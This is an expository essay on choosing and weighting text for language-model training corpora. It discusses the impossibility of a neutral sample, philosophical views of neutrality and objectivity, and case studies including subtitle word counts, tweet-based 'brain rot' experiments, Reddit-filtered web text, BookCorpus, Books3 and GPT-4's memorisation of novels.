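Google Books offers counts of words and phrases from millions of scanned books, and researchers have used them to trace cultural change over two centuries. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, point out that the collection is like a library with one copy of each book, so a novel that sold millions of copies counts as much as one that hardly anybody opened. A single prolific author can noticeably raise the frequency of a phrase, whether or not people read her. They also found that scientific writing makes up a growing share of the collection during the twentieth century, so scientists' vocabulary can appear to spread through the culture when only the number of scientific books has grown.

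The criticism is fair when someone uses the counts to measure what people were reading or thinking about. But counting each book once would be quite sensible for a historian of publishing.

For earlier periods, the sample is limited to the texts that happened to survive, before anyone chooses what to count. The historian Ada Palmer and the security writer Bruce Schneier give a Roman example in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026). Cicero wrote about 10% of the Latin that survives from ancient Rome, but his works contain 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". He therefore used the word about 21 times as often, per word of text, as all the other surviving authors combined (0.70/0.10 against 0.30/0.90). Without him, its frequency in surviving Latin would fall by two thirds. A historian who counted words would conclude that Romans in general were preoccupied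 with their republic, although most of the evidence comes from one politician.

Counting each author once would reduce Cicero's influence, but the sample would still leave out the Romans whose writing is lost and the great majority who wrote nothing anyone would have kept.

*What does EEBO represent?*, from the Linguistic DNA research project on the history of English, concludes that Early English Books Online (EEBO) represents "nothing at all" in the statistical sense. EEBO is a large collection of works printed between 1476 and 1700, and a book is in it because a copy happened to survive, was available for scanning and interested the scholars involved. The project still uses EEBO, but treats its statistics as facts about the collection and relies on historical knowledge for any wider claim.

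The same article shows how the share of women's writing would vary with the purpose. To compare men's writing with women's, a scholar would want equal amounts of both. A sample that represented writers in proportion to their numbers would contain little by women, since few of them got into print. A sample that represented what people read would require finding out how many people read women's books, which would be a research project in itself.

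### A case in which evidence decided between sources

The best evidence that a stated purpose can settle the choice of what to count comes from psychology. People recognise common words faster than rare ones, so psychologists who study reading need to know how common each word is. They often use a lexical decision task, in which a volunteer sees a string of letters and presses a button to show whether it is a word. A good set of word counts should predict how long volunteers take to respond.

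For decades, many psychologists relied on word counts from the Brown corpus that Kucera and Francis published in 1967. The six opinions of 1963 therefore also influenced experiments on reading.

Marc Brysbaert and Boris New compared those counts with several others in *Moving Beyond Kucera and Francis* (2009). They collected about 51 million words of subtitles from 8,388 films and television episodes, and checked how well each set of counts predicted response times from large published experiments. The subtitle counts predicted them much better than the Brown corpus counts did. They also did better than counts from other written sources, at least for the words of one or two syllables that most experiments use.

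Size was another possible explanation, since the Brown corpus has only a million words. Brysbaert and New found that larger collections gave better predictions, but that the benefit levelled off somewhere between 16 and 30 million words. *Assessing the Usefulness of Google Books' Word Frequencies* (Brysbaert, Keuleers and New, 2011) tested counts from 131 billion words of American books, over 2,500 times as much text as the subtitles. The book counts explained 11% less of the variation in response times than the subtitle counts did.

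In the 2009 study, Brysbaert and New also tried counting documents instead of words. The number of films in which a word occurs predicted response times better than its total number of occurrences, partly because of names. A word that is also a character's name may come up hundreds of times in one film and hardly ever elsewhere.

Subtitles probably do well because film dialogue resembles everyday conversation more closely than most printed prose does. Audience size cannot explain this, since a film that flopped counted as much as a blockbuster. The finding applies to how quickly people recognise English words, and a researcher who wanted to predict the vocabulary of patent applications would do better to use patents. But because the psychologists had said what the counts were for, they could choose between sources by testing them, without appealing to taste or cultural importance.

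### Speech that nobody records

The British National Corpus guide calls conversation "the dominant component of general language", whether measured by what people produce or by what they receive. The corpus's builders believed that an ideal general corpus would contain a high proportion of speech, but they settled for 10% because recording and transcribing speech costs so much more than acquiring text.

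The builders had to recruit volunteers to record natural conversation, so they gave 124 adults around the United Kingdom portable tape recorders for up to a week. They aimed for equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers from six age groups and four social classes. Where possible, the volunteers told people about the recording only afterwards, and erased it if anybody objected. This produced about 700 hours of tape. Recording only volunteers' conversations would have missed most lectures, trials and broadcasts, in which a few people speak to many, so the builders collected those separately and made them more than half of the spoken material.

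Palmer and Schneier argue that language models have very little access to unscripted conversation, which is the vast majority of speech. They expect this gap to distort what the models learn about people as well as about style. They note that an argument on social media leaves a permanent written record, while the conversation in which the two sides make up usually leaves none. A corpus of online text would then make people seem more quarrelsome than they are. This is plausible, but Palmer and Schneier do not measure how large the effect is.

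Scripts can fill part of the gap. The subtitle studies suggest that film dialogue is close enough to real speech for some purposes, and one contributor to Raineri and Debras's collection uses plays to study how people talked in nineteenth-century France. But scripts have their own skew. According to Palmer and Schneier, police dramas make up a quarter of prime-time television, so murder comes up much more often in scripted talk than in most people's lives.

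Reweighting existing text cannot supply private conversation, so developers would have to collect it. At least one startup has begun paying people to record their phone calls for AI training. Palmer and Schneier call this a niche idea and think anything on a large scale would raise massive privacy concerns.

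## The argument that no neutral sample exists

Sampling theory lets a developer check whether she has sampled a population correctly, but it gives her no reason to count documents rather than words or readers. The argument that no corpus can be neutral starts from that gap. It has four premises:

1. Anyone who builds a corpus fixes a population of texts, a unit of counting and a weight for each source.
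2. Different choices of these give different samples.
3. Neither logic nor the facts about text single out one choice.
4. A choice that logic and the facts do not force expresses somebody's purpose or preference.

A neutral sample would not favour any standpoint or depend on anyone's preferences. If the argument's premises are true, every corpus depends on someone's purpose or preference, so no corpus is neutral.

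Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that a corpus builder always adopts some "language ideology", the linguists' term for people's often unspoken beliefs about language and its use. The appropriate ideology depends on the goals of the work, and one ideology may conflict with another, so "there is no truly general-purpose corpus". In a popular version of the argument, *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*, Humphreys (2025) says that people cannot organise information about the world without distorting it. Every flat map of a globe distorts something, and his example is the Mercator map, on which Greenland looks about as large as Africa, although Africa is 14 times larger.

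Premise 1 is hard to deny. A developer who accepts whatever settings came with her software still trains on some texts in some proportions.

Premise 2 needs a qualification, because weights matter only where sources differ. The level of support for a policy in a mixture is a weighted average of the levels in its sources, so it lies between the lowest and the highest. If support ran from 48% in novels to 52% in newspapers, no change of weights could move the overall level by more than four points. In the invented town with the bypass, support ran from 30% to 90%, so a different way of counting could reverse the majority. The qualification is small, since tweets, novels and journal articles differ in many ways.

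Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. There are at least four ways to try to pick a single corpus without relying on anyone's preferences.

### Taking all the text there is

A developer who trained her model once on every text in existence would seem to make no choice about which texts to favour.

Nobody can collect everything people have written, and Gururangan and colleagues point out that nobody can draw a uniform random sample of it either. The available texts are the product of earlier selections. Institutions, for example, have favoured the voices of colonisers over those of the people they colonised in their archives.

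Even for text already on the developer's disks, "all of it" could mean every copy of a document or only one. Much of the web is boilerplate, such as privacy policies that many sites copy with few changes. Counting every copy may give privacy policies more weight than poetry, but a developer who counts only one has decided that repetition is irrelevant. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute discarded three quarters of its filtered web pages as duplicates or near-duplicates, so the two methods would have produced very different collections.

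Counting everything also gives influence to whoever publishes the most. Suppose the web has a million pages about a new drug, half of them favourable, and the manufacturer generates another million favourable pages overnight. Now 75% of the pages are favourable, although nobody has changed their mind. A developer has to either judge that the new pages are spam and remove them, or let the manufacturer set the proportions.

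Averaging over more texts reduces the errors that writers make independently, but not the errors they all share. If writers make independent errors of typical size s, the average of n of them has an error of about s/√n, so with 10,000 writers it shrinks to a hundredth of s. *Can LLMs Be Unbiased?*, a blog essay written with the help of an AI model, uses the term "aggregation fallacy" for the mistaken hope that biases will cancel out in a big enough collection. Its example is a thousand texts that take a certain economic system for granted and ten that question it. Another thousand texts from the same society would not correct the imbalance.

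### Giving every source an equal share

A developer could instead give every source the same weight, reasoning that equal treatment favours nobody. As in the invented town, each kind of text's share then depends on how she divides the text into sources. The table shows four ways of dividing the same tweets, books, newspapers and journals. Every source gets an equal share, and if a source contains several kinds of text, each kind gets an equal part of that share.

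| Sources | Tweets | Books | Newspapers | Journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited text; edited text | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Tweets; books; periodicals | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| Tweets; books; newspapers; journals | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Tweets; novels; other books; newspapers; science journals; humanities journals | 17% | 33% | 17% | 33% |

(The top row does not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

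If each category of text gets equal weight and tweets are one category, they make up half of the corpus when there are two categories and a sixth when there are six. A developer who wants fewer tweets can therefore split the other text into more categories and still describe the weighting as equal.

Someone building a corpus could borrow an existing classification, but whoever created it will have had their own reasons for choosing its categories. In the Dewey Decimal system, used by many libraries, about 65 of the 100 sections on religion cover Christianity and one covers Islam. Humphreys explains that the library where the system originated had a strong focus on Christianity. A corpus with the same amount of text from every section would contain about 65 times as much about Christianity as about Islam, although by his figures there are 2.3 billion Christians and about 2 billion Muslims.

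Philosophers know this problem from the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no evidence favoring one possibility over another should treat them all as equally probable. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed how badly this rule can fail. He imagined an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) drawn at random. He asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

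- Choose both ends of the chord at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the opposite third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
- Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
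- Choose the midpoint of the chord at random from the whole area of the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats its own possibilities equally, and nothing in the question favours any of them.

In 1973 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that the answer should not depend on the circle's size or position, because Bertrand had specified neither. He imagined throwing straws from a distance onto a circle on the floor, and showed that only 1/2 meets this requirement. Alon Drory replied in 2015 that the same reasoning gives 1/3 if one chooses the ends of the chord with a spinner, and 1/4 if one chooses its midpoint by throwing a dart. Symmetry therefore gives a single answer only after someone has specified how to choose the chord.

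A developer who avoids grouping text and treats its smallest units equally still has to decide whether those units are words, documents, writers or acts of reading. She might try this approach because text, unlike the chords of a circle, comes in finite amounts.

### Letting the purpose decide

Every flat map distorts, but geographers can give good reasons for preferring one projection once a map has a stated use. Mercator's projection preserves angles, which helps sailors steer by compass, while other projections preserve areas, which helps people compare the sizes of countries. Similarly, psychologists who wanted to predict how fast people recognise words could show that film subtitles worked better than books.

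This is probably the best way to choose a corpus, but choosing this way means accepting the argument's conclusion that every corpus depends on somebody's purpose or preference. Its advantage is that people can give reasons for and against the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, the sociologist Max Weber took a similar view of social science. He thought social life is too complex to describe in full, so researchers have to select, and they select what their values make significant. Once a researcher has settled on a question, though, the answer does not depend on who she is. For example, anyone can check whether a corpus predicts the vocabulary of patent applications, even though few people want one that does.

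A general chatbot has no single purpose that its developer can use to weight sources. Suppose 90% of the questions people ask it are casual and 10% are medical. If she weights purposes by how often they come up, medicine gets 10%. If she also weights them by harm, and thinks a medical mistake does 20 times as much harm as a casual one, medicine gets 69% (10 × 20 = 200, out of 200 + 90 = 290). She now has to weight purposes instead of sources, which is some progress because evidence about the harm of medical mistakes is easier to find than evidence that books are better than tweets.

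### Weighting by reliability

Someone who cares mainly about accuracy may see no point in balancing standpoints. On this view, a corpus should favour whatever is true, and a developer who gives errors the same weight as truths misleads people.

False balance means presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as if they had similar backing. If 95 out of 100 careful studies find that a treatment does not work and five find that it does, a corpus that gives both conclusions equal space counts each of the five 19 times as much as each of the 95. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) warns that a chatbot that presents opposing views equally can mislead its users in this way. It adds that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, in which case a developer who wants to be neutral may have to include worse material.

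The case for weighting texts by reliability is strong for settled questions of fact. The boiling point of ethanol does not depend on anyone's politics, so a developer who wants correct answers has evidence for favoring some texts over others. But that choice still depends on her aim, which not everyone shares. A historian of medicine would want to keep the mistaken textbooks, and somebody building a detector for health misinformation would need many examples of it.

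Reliability gives much less guidance about everything else. A lullaby is neither reliable nor unreliable. Whether a country should accept more refugees is partly a question of values, which fact-checkers can't rate. The philosopher Philip Kitcher points out that there are far too many truths to pursue, and that most are of no interest, such as the number of offside positions in a minor football competition. Somebody has to decide which truths matter, and a corpus of only true statements can still be lopsided in what it emphasizes. Ten thousand accurate reports of crimes by immigrants, with none of crimes by anybody else, would be reliable but would give readers a very misleading picture of who commits crime.

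Somebody also has to judge which sources are reliable. Gururangan and colleagues cite research from 2018 which found that readers are more likely to trust news as factual if it matches their own politics. Experts should do better, but they are limited to the knowledge of their time. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who attacked the idea of a single scientific method, argued that the Catholic Church had the better case against Galileo by the scientific standards of the seventeenth century. Telescopes were unreliable for observing the sky, and nobody had detected the small yearly shifts in the positions of stars that a moving Earth should produce. If Feyerabend was right, a corpus of the sources judged most reliable in 1630 might have left Galileo out. John Stuart Mill thought people should never suppress a belief, because even an implausible one may be true or contain some truth. A developer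 can follow Mill by including some dissenting sources, but she has to decide how many.

Premise 3 therefore does not apply to settled facts once the developer has decided to aim at the truth. It still applies to the rest of the corpus and to the question of how much of the corpus should be about settled facts.

### Choices made for convenience

Premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because people also make choices arbitrarily or to save trouble. Gururangan and colleagues note that developers rely on Wikipedia partly because it is large, easy to use and permissively licensed. Someone who downloads it for those reasons prefers to save time, but she is not taking sides.

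The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar debate among philosophers of science. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept or reject a hypothesis. The evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide how much risk of error to tolerate, and that depends on how bad the error would be. In a drug trial, for example, people will die of side effects if she wrongly accepts that the drug is safe, or for lack of treatment if she wrongly rejects it.

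Isaac Levi replied in 1960 that scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards. One such standard is to reject the hypothesis that a treatment has no effect if data at least as extreme as those observed would turn up less than 5% of the time when the hypothesis is true. The 5% threshold is largely arbitrary, but a scientist who applies it is not making an ethical judgement of her own.

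In the same way, a developer who copies last year's mixture because everybody else does is following a convention. But a choice that nobody made for political reasons can still have lopsided effects. Wikipedia has a persistent gender imbalance among its editors and limited coverage of rural areas, and a corpus that relies on it will have those gaps too. Heather Douglas, another philosopher of science, found something similar in studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous, and whether they were classified cautiously or leniently affected how dangerous dioxin appeared to be.

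It helps to separate a developer's aims from the effects of her choices. *The Spirit of Anti-Neutralism* (2014), a post on the political philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, defends neutrality of aim for governments but calls neutrality of effect a "bizarre ideal". A developer who chose her mixture weights by lottery would be neutral in aim, but the weights could still favour one side of a dispute.

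If "preference" in premise 4 means a preference for one side, the premise is false. If it includes preferences for what is cheap or familiar, the premise is close to true, but the conclusion is then less of an accusation than it sounds, because every corpus could reflect somebody's preferences without developers spreading propaganda.

### The case against political neutrality

In July 2025 the United States government announced in an executive order that AI companies wanting its business must make sure their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Humphreys points out that the order treats diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as an example of biased ideology, and he concludes that AI without ideology is a fantasy. But one government's partisan idea of neutrality doesn't prove that every idea of neutrality must be partisan.

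Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, is impossible in theory as well as in practice. Anyone who values neutrality already affirms other values, such as tolerance and civility. The political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderates have a position too. Doing nothing favours the stronger side. Nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and other people's intentions are hidden. In practice, people with biases write and select the training data. A language model's answers also vary by chance, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a biased answer.

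The claim about doing nothing has a history in political philosophy. Alan Montefiore described two children who each ask their father to support them in a quarrel. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, explains that the philosopher Joseph Raz used this case to show that one can be neutral without being fair.

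Raz also doubted that one can always tell which action is neutral. His example was Uruguay, which traded with neither Somalia nor Ethiopia when the two were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something useful that only one of them was short of. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay had to start supplying that country to be neutral. On the ordinary understanding, doing so would have broken its neutrality. Raz concluded that whether an action is neutral depends on the baseline one compares it with, and that there are always rival baselines with no rational grounds for preferring one. Wojciech Sadurski replied that rational expectations settle which baseline to use, since both countries went to war with some idea of who would supply them. Iwasa answers that rational expectations can differ too, depending on what people assume.

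A developer faces the same difficulty with Icelandic, which has few speakers and so makes up a small share of the web. If she adds more Icelandic, she favours it relative to the web as she finds it, but if she leaves its share unchanged, she disadvantages it relative to a sample that gives every language an equal share.

Iwasa also argues from arithmetic. If two citizens want −4 and 6 units of some good, the government can be neutral by supplying 1, which is five units from each. But if a third wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa suggests that the government could approximate neutrality by supplying an absurd amount such as 1,000. That is true only if one compares the distances as ratios. The distances would be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are within about 1% of one another, but the largest and smallest would differ by 10 units, compared with 5 if the government supplied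 1.

Some of these arguments apply to a corpus better than others. The lack of a neutral midpoint is a serious problem for a chatbot that has to give one answer, but a corpus can include writing by radicals, conservatives and moderates. The argument from tolerance is weaker than it seems, because a referee can value fair play without favoring either team. Raz's point about baselines is the strongest, because the developer has to decide how much of each side to include, and any reason she gives will assume some baseline.

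### Unequal degrees of bias

People sometimes infer from the claim that no corpus is neutral that all corpora are equally biased, and then that developers may as well use whichever they like. Bleeding Heart Libertarians describes the political version of this argument, that the state cannot avoid promoting some conception of the good and so might as well promote a true one.

The inference is a mistake. Every flat map has some distortion, but a child's sketch of the world from memory will usually be worse than a professional map in both areas and angles. Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that "one can deviate from complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent", but Iwasa presents Raz as arguing that a state cannot even approximate neutrality. The two claims are compatible if degrees of neutrality are relative to a baseline. Once somebody has chosen a baseline, we can measure how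 far an action departs from it, but Raz thought that nothing settles which baseline to choose.

Some comparisons give the same result whichever baseline one picks. Suppose 40% of a country's adults want to abolish its monarchy, but 60% of the published words on the subject are in favour of abolition. Some people would match the corpus to the adults, some to the published words, and some would give each side half the space.

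| | Share in favour of abolition | Distance from 40% (adults) | Distance from 50% (equal space) | Distance from 60% (published words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 45% | 5 points | 5 points | 15 points |
| Corpus B | 55% | 15 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Corpus C | 95% | 55 points | 45 points | 35 points |

To rank A and B, one has to choose between the adults and the published words as the standard. C is further off than A or B by all three standards, so anyone who accepts any of those standards has a reason to reject C. An ardent republican might like C best because most of it takes her side, but she could hardly call that a standard of neutrality.

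Humphreys mentions that Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek and Qwen, censor information about the events of Tiananmen Square in line with their government's position. If every account of the 1989 killings there were removed from a corpus, its coverage of that subject would be worse whether one cares about the number of writers, the number of readers or the reliability of the sources.

Humphreys also thinks that anyone who corrects one bias inevitably introduces another. Even if that is true, the new bias can be much smaller. If equal space is the standard, a developer who switched from corpus C to corpus A would replace a 45-point tilt towards abolition with a 5-point tilt against it. Poibeau denies that there is any norm for removing bias from a model but accepts that biases vary in degree, and it is hard to see how they could without a norm to measure them by.

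An ideal that nobody can reach may still be useful. Balint (2015), in *Identity Claims*, describes state neutrality as unrealisable but still a guide to action. On this account, neutrality makes sense only in relation to a particular range of things, such as people's ways of life. A developer could likewise try to be even-handed about a list of disputes without claiming to be neutral about everything.

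### Objectivity without a view from nowhere

The philosopher Thomas Nagel used the phrase "view from nowhere" for a conception of the world that does not depend on any perspective. He described three steps towards it. First, we realise that our perceptions come from things acting on our bodies. Second, we realise that those things also affect other objects and can exist unperceived, so their true nature need not resemble how they look to us. Third, we try to conceive of that nature independently of any viewpoint. For example, a room's temperature is the same for two people who disagree about whether the room is hot.

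A corpus cannot describe the world as it is in itself, even if physics can, because every writer has a perspective. A perfect description of that kind would also not determine how many pages a corpus should give to each part of the world.

The feminist theorist Donna Haraway rejected Nagel's kind of ideal in a 1988 essay. According to *Haraway, D. (1988) 'Situated Knowledges'* (2026), a short summary of the essay, she held that people always know things from particular positions and are most objective when they recognise this. She also rejected the relativist idea that all perspectives are equivalent, so her work doesn't support the claim that all corpora are equally biased.

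Haraway is one of the standpoint theorists, who believe that the perspectives of underprivileged groups bring knowledge that other people miss. If they are right, a developer has a reason to give those groups' writing more than its proportional share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several doubts about the theory, such as whether class, race and gender shape theories in physics, and whether a more democratic science would be more reliable. The doubt about physics is less relevant to a corpus, since much of what people write is about how they live.

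The philosopher Helen Longino treats objectivity as a feature of communities. In her view, a method of inquiry is "objective to the degree that it permits transformative criticism". She sets four conditions for a community of researchers:

- It has recognised channels for criticism, such as peer review.
- Its members share some standards for assessing theories.
- Criticism changes what they do in the long run.
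- All qualified practitioners have equal intellectual authority.

Longino wrote the conditions for science, but they also fit the process of building a corpus, and people can apply them without first agreeing on a baseline. The Allen Institute published the sources and weights of Dolma 3 Mix, so anyone can object to its heavy share of mathematics and computer code. Nobody outside OpenAI can criticize the contents of GPT-3's two book collections in the same way. On Longino's account, the process behind Dolma 3 Mix is therefore more objective in one respect, even if a critic dislikes the mixture.

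Publication provides a channel for criticism but doesn't guarantee that the other conditions are met. A developer could publish everything and then ignore the complaints, or listen only to other computer scientists. Critics of Longino also ask who counts as qualified. That question is harder for a chatbot's corpus than for a physics experiment, because novelists, nurses and Icelandic speakers all know things about the text that its developers may not. A secretive company might also, through luck or skill, have a more balanced corpus than an open one, although outsiders couldn't tell.

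## Text chosen by the public: social media, bestsellers and classics

A developer who accepts that her corpus will reflect somebody's preferences may want it to reflect the public's rather than her own. She could give extra weight to what people post, what they buy, or what they still read a century later. This would hand the choice to other people without making the corpus neutral, so it matters who those people are and what kind of writing they reward.

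### Social media and its most active users

Anyone with a phone can post on social media without an editor's approval, so it includes people who will never publish a book or an article, writing about the day's events in the words they use with friends. It is probably developers' best bulk source of slang, jokes and back-and-forth argument. The best case for weighting it heavily is that a corpus meant to represent people should draw most on the source with the most writers.

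But most of those people write very little. For Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, about a thousand survey respondents let researchers look up their accounts. Between June and September 2021, 25% of users posted 97% of the tweets (The Star, *Study*, 2021). The average member of that quarter therefore posted 97 times as much as the average member of the other three quarters (97/25 against 3/75). These figures date from before Twitter became X, but Pew later found much the same on TikTok, where the most active quarter of users uploaded 98% of the videos (Gutelle, 2024).

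A developer could give every account equal space, which would cut the active quarter's share from 97% to 25%. But the quiet three quarters wrote only 3% of the tweets, so she could keep just 1% of all tweets from the active quarter and would have to discard the other 96%. If she instead kept everything and repeated the quiet users' tweets, the model would be trained on each of them about 97 times and might memorize them. Neither method adds text from people who never post.

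Much of what the heavy users post is also a reaction to somebody else. According to Social Media Today, only 14% of their posts were original tweets. A model learns little from a reply such as "exactly, and he did it twice" unless the developer has kept the tweet it answers.

### An experiment with popular tweets

Readers make a further selection when they like and share posts, and a developer could use the counts of likes and shares as weights. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how that might affect a model. The title borrows a popular term for the supposed effect of trivial online content on people's minds.

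Xing and colleagues built two pairs of datasets from a million public tweets. In the first pair, "junk" tweets were both short (under 30 tokens) and popular (more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes), while control tweets were long (over 100 tokens) and had no likes or other responses. In the second pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sorted tweets by content, marking conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasting about one's lifestyle as junk. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76% of the time. Each dataset had about 1.22 million tokens.

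The researchers then took four finished models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, continued their pretraining on the tweets, and then briefly trained each one to follow instructions. For one model, Llama 3 8B, they also varied the share of junk. The table shows its scores for the datasets based on popularity and length.

| | No tweets | 0% junk | 20% junk | 50% junk | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
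| School science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
| Finding and using information in a long text | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

On science questions, the model trained on junk scored 15 points below the one trained on control tweets. In 84% of its errors, it had answered without reasoning first. Junk lowered the score less in the datasets that GPT-4o mini had sorted by content. The science score fell from 76.6 with no junk to 67.7 with only junk, but training on 80% junk gave as high a score as training on none.

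Popular tweets might have done harm because they were short, so Xing and colleagues also tested popularity and length separately. Selecting by popularity alone lowered the score on science questions by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for selecting by length alone. On long texts, selecting by length did more harm, lowering the score by 16.9 points compared with 13.7 for popularity. Popularity therefore seems to do some harm of its own. Further training on ordinary instructions helped, but even after 50,000 examples the model's science score was about 17 points below the original.

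These results are a good reason not to select tweets by their likes, but a weaker reason to exclude tweets altogether. The models were small by current standards, and this stage of their training used only tweets. A real pretraining corpus would mix them with a thousand or a million times as much other writing, and the 20% column suggests that dilution helps a great deal. Even the unpopular tweets lowered the model's scores on all three tests, so part of the damage may come from training a finished model on unfamiliar text. The tests also didn't cover the things that tweets ought to teach well, such as understanding jokes, so a model that got worse at school science might have improved in ways they didn't measure.

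### Reddit votes as a filter

OpenAI used public approval to select the entire corpus for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. It collected the web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points of karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. A post starts with one point, so two more upvotes than downvotes were enough.

This is weighting by popularity with only two possible weights. Pages below the threshold got a weight of zero, and every other page got the same weight, whether its link had three points or thirty thousand, so a few viral hits could not fill the corpus. The rule also mostly selected articles written for other websites, so the results for short, popular tweets don't directly apply to it.

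Selecting pages by Reddit upvotes filtered out most spam and spared OpenAI's staff from judging millions of pages themselves. But people may upvote a page because it is true, funny or infuriating, and the method counted all these votes equally. It also missed good pages that nobody posted, or that were posted where or when few people would see them. Reddit users are also not a cross-section of readers. OpenAI kept the method for GPT-3 and gave the selected pages extra weight.

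### Bestsellers and self-published novels

A publisher has paid to edit and promote a typical bestseller, and many readers have then bought it. For a developer who believes in reception weighting, this makes bestsellers close to the best text available, and the builders of the British National Corpus used bestseller lists for the same reason. Books also teach a model things that posts cannot. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a paper on a large collection of openly licensed text, recommends books as "carefully edited, long-form prose" from which a model can learn to keep a story coherent and to connect distant passages.

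Sales are an imperfect record of reading, since people buy books as presents or give up on them after a chapter. They also leave out people who borrow books or do not read any. Recent bestsellers are in copyright, so the book collections that researchers have been able to examine are substitutes for them.

The best documented book dataset is BookCorpus, which Google used to train BERT and OpenAI used to train the first GPT. Its creators described it as 11,038 free books by unpublished authors. The books came from Smashwords, where writers publish their own ebooks. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) obtained the files and found only 7,185 different books. They also found that 98 files were empty and that hundreds of books had lost part of their text. Many duplicates were copies of one book filed under several genres, so a thriller with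 a love story could count twice.

Romance made up 26.1% of BookCorpus, compared with 16.0% of all the books listed on Smashwords in 2021. BookCorpus had 600 vampire books and 330 in the category "literature". Bandy and Vincent think the high share of romance may reflect the market, because self-publishing authors find that "kinky" romance sells especially well. The books in BookCorpus were free, but their authors worked in that market. One of the books, *The Cop and the Girl from the Coffee Shop*, is tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female". Bandy and Vincent see little harm in adults choosing to read such a book, but they worry that a model trained on many of them will reproduce the stereotypes for people who didn't choose to read them.

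Output on Smashwords is uneven too, though less so than on Twitter. Among its free books in 2021, the most productive 10% of authors wrote 59% of the words. If BookCorpus had the same ratio of authors to books, about 3,200 people wrote it. (Bandy and Vincent give 3,490, but they seem to have typed 7,815 books instead of 7,185.)

Books3 is closer to what bookshops sell. According to *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025), the programmer Shawn Presser assembled it from about 195,000 pirated ebooks on a file-sharing site called Bibliotik. He wanted to give independent developers the kind of data that OpenAI had. Meta used Books3 to train Llama. More than 30,000 titles came from Penguin Random House, 14,000 from HarperCollins and 7,000 from Macmillan, so three companies published over a quarter of the books. Almost 80% dated from 2000 to 2019, and nearly 14% from 2013 and 2014 alone, probably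 because Bibliotik's users were busiest then.

People who upload pirated ebooks chose these books, and some of their choices were eccentric. *Revealed*, an article in *The Atlantic*, lists 102 pulp novels by L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, and 90 books by the creationist pastor John F. MacArthur.

### Which books models can recall

A book's popularity also affects how often it appears in the rest of a model's training data, whatever weight the developer gives to books. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They took 100 short passages, each containing only one name, from each of 571 works of fiction. They then removed the name and asked the model to supply it. A researcher who tried the task without looking anything up got none right, and answering "Mary" every time would have been right 0.6% of the time.

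| Type of book | Names that GPT-4 supplied correctly |
|---|---|
| Classics published before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Horror | 5.4% |
| Bestsellers, 1924–2020 | 3.3% |
| Romance | 2.9% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% |
| Fiction in English from outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% on the first Harry Potter book, but it did barely better on bestsellers as a group than on prize nominees. Popularity on the web predicted its score better than a place on a bestseller list did. Chang and colleagues searched for ten-word strings from each book and found that GPT-4 did better on books with more matches. The rank correlation between its score and the number of Google results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. Many matches for books in copyright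 came from reader reviews, quotation pages and study guides, so web crawls give extra weight to the public's favourites. School syllabuses add weight too, because the novels on them get study guides.

Chang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to date passages. Its error averaged 0.6 years for the tenth of books it recalled best and 14.5 years for the tenth it recalled worst. When it got a name wrong, the name it gave was more likely to come from a book it recalled well than from one it recalled poorly.

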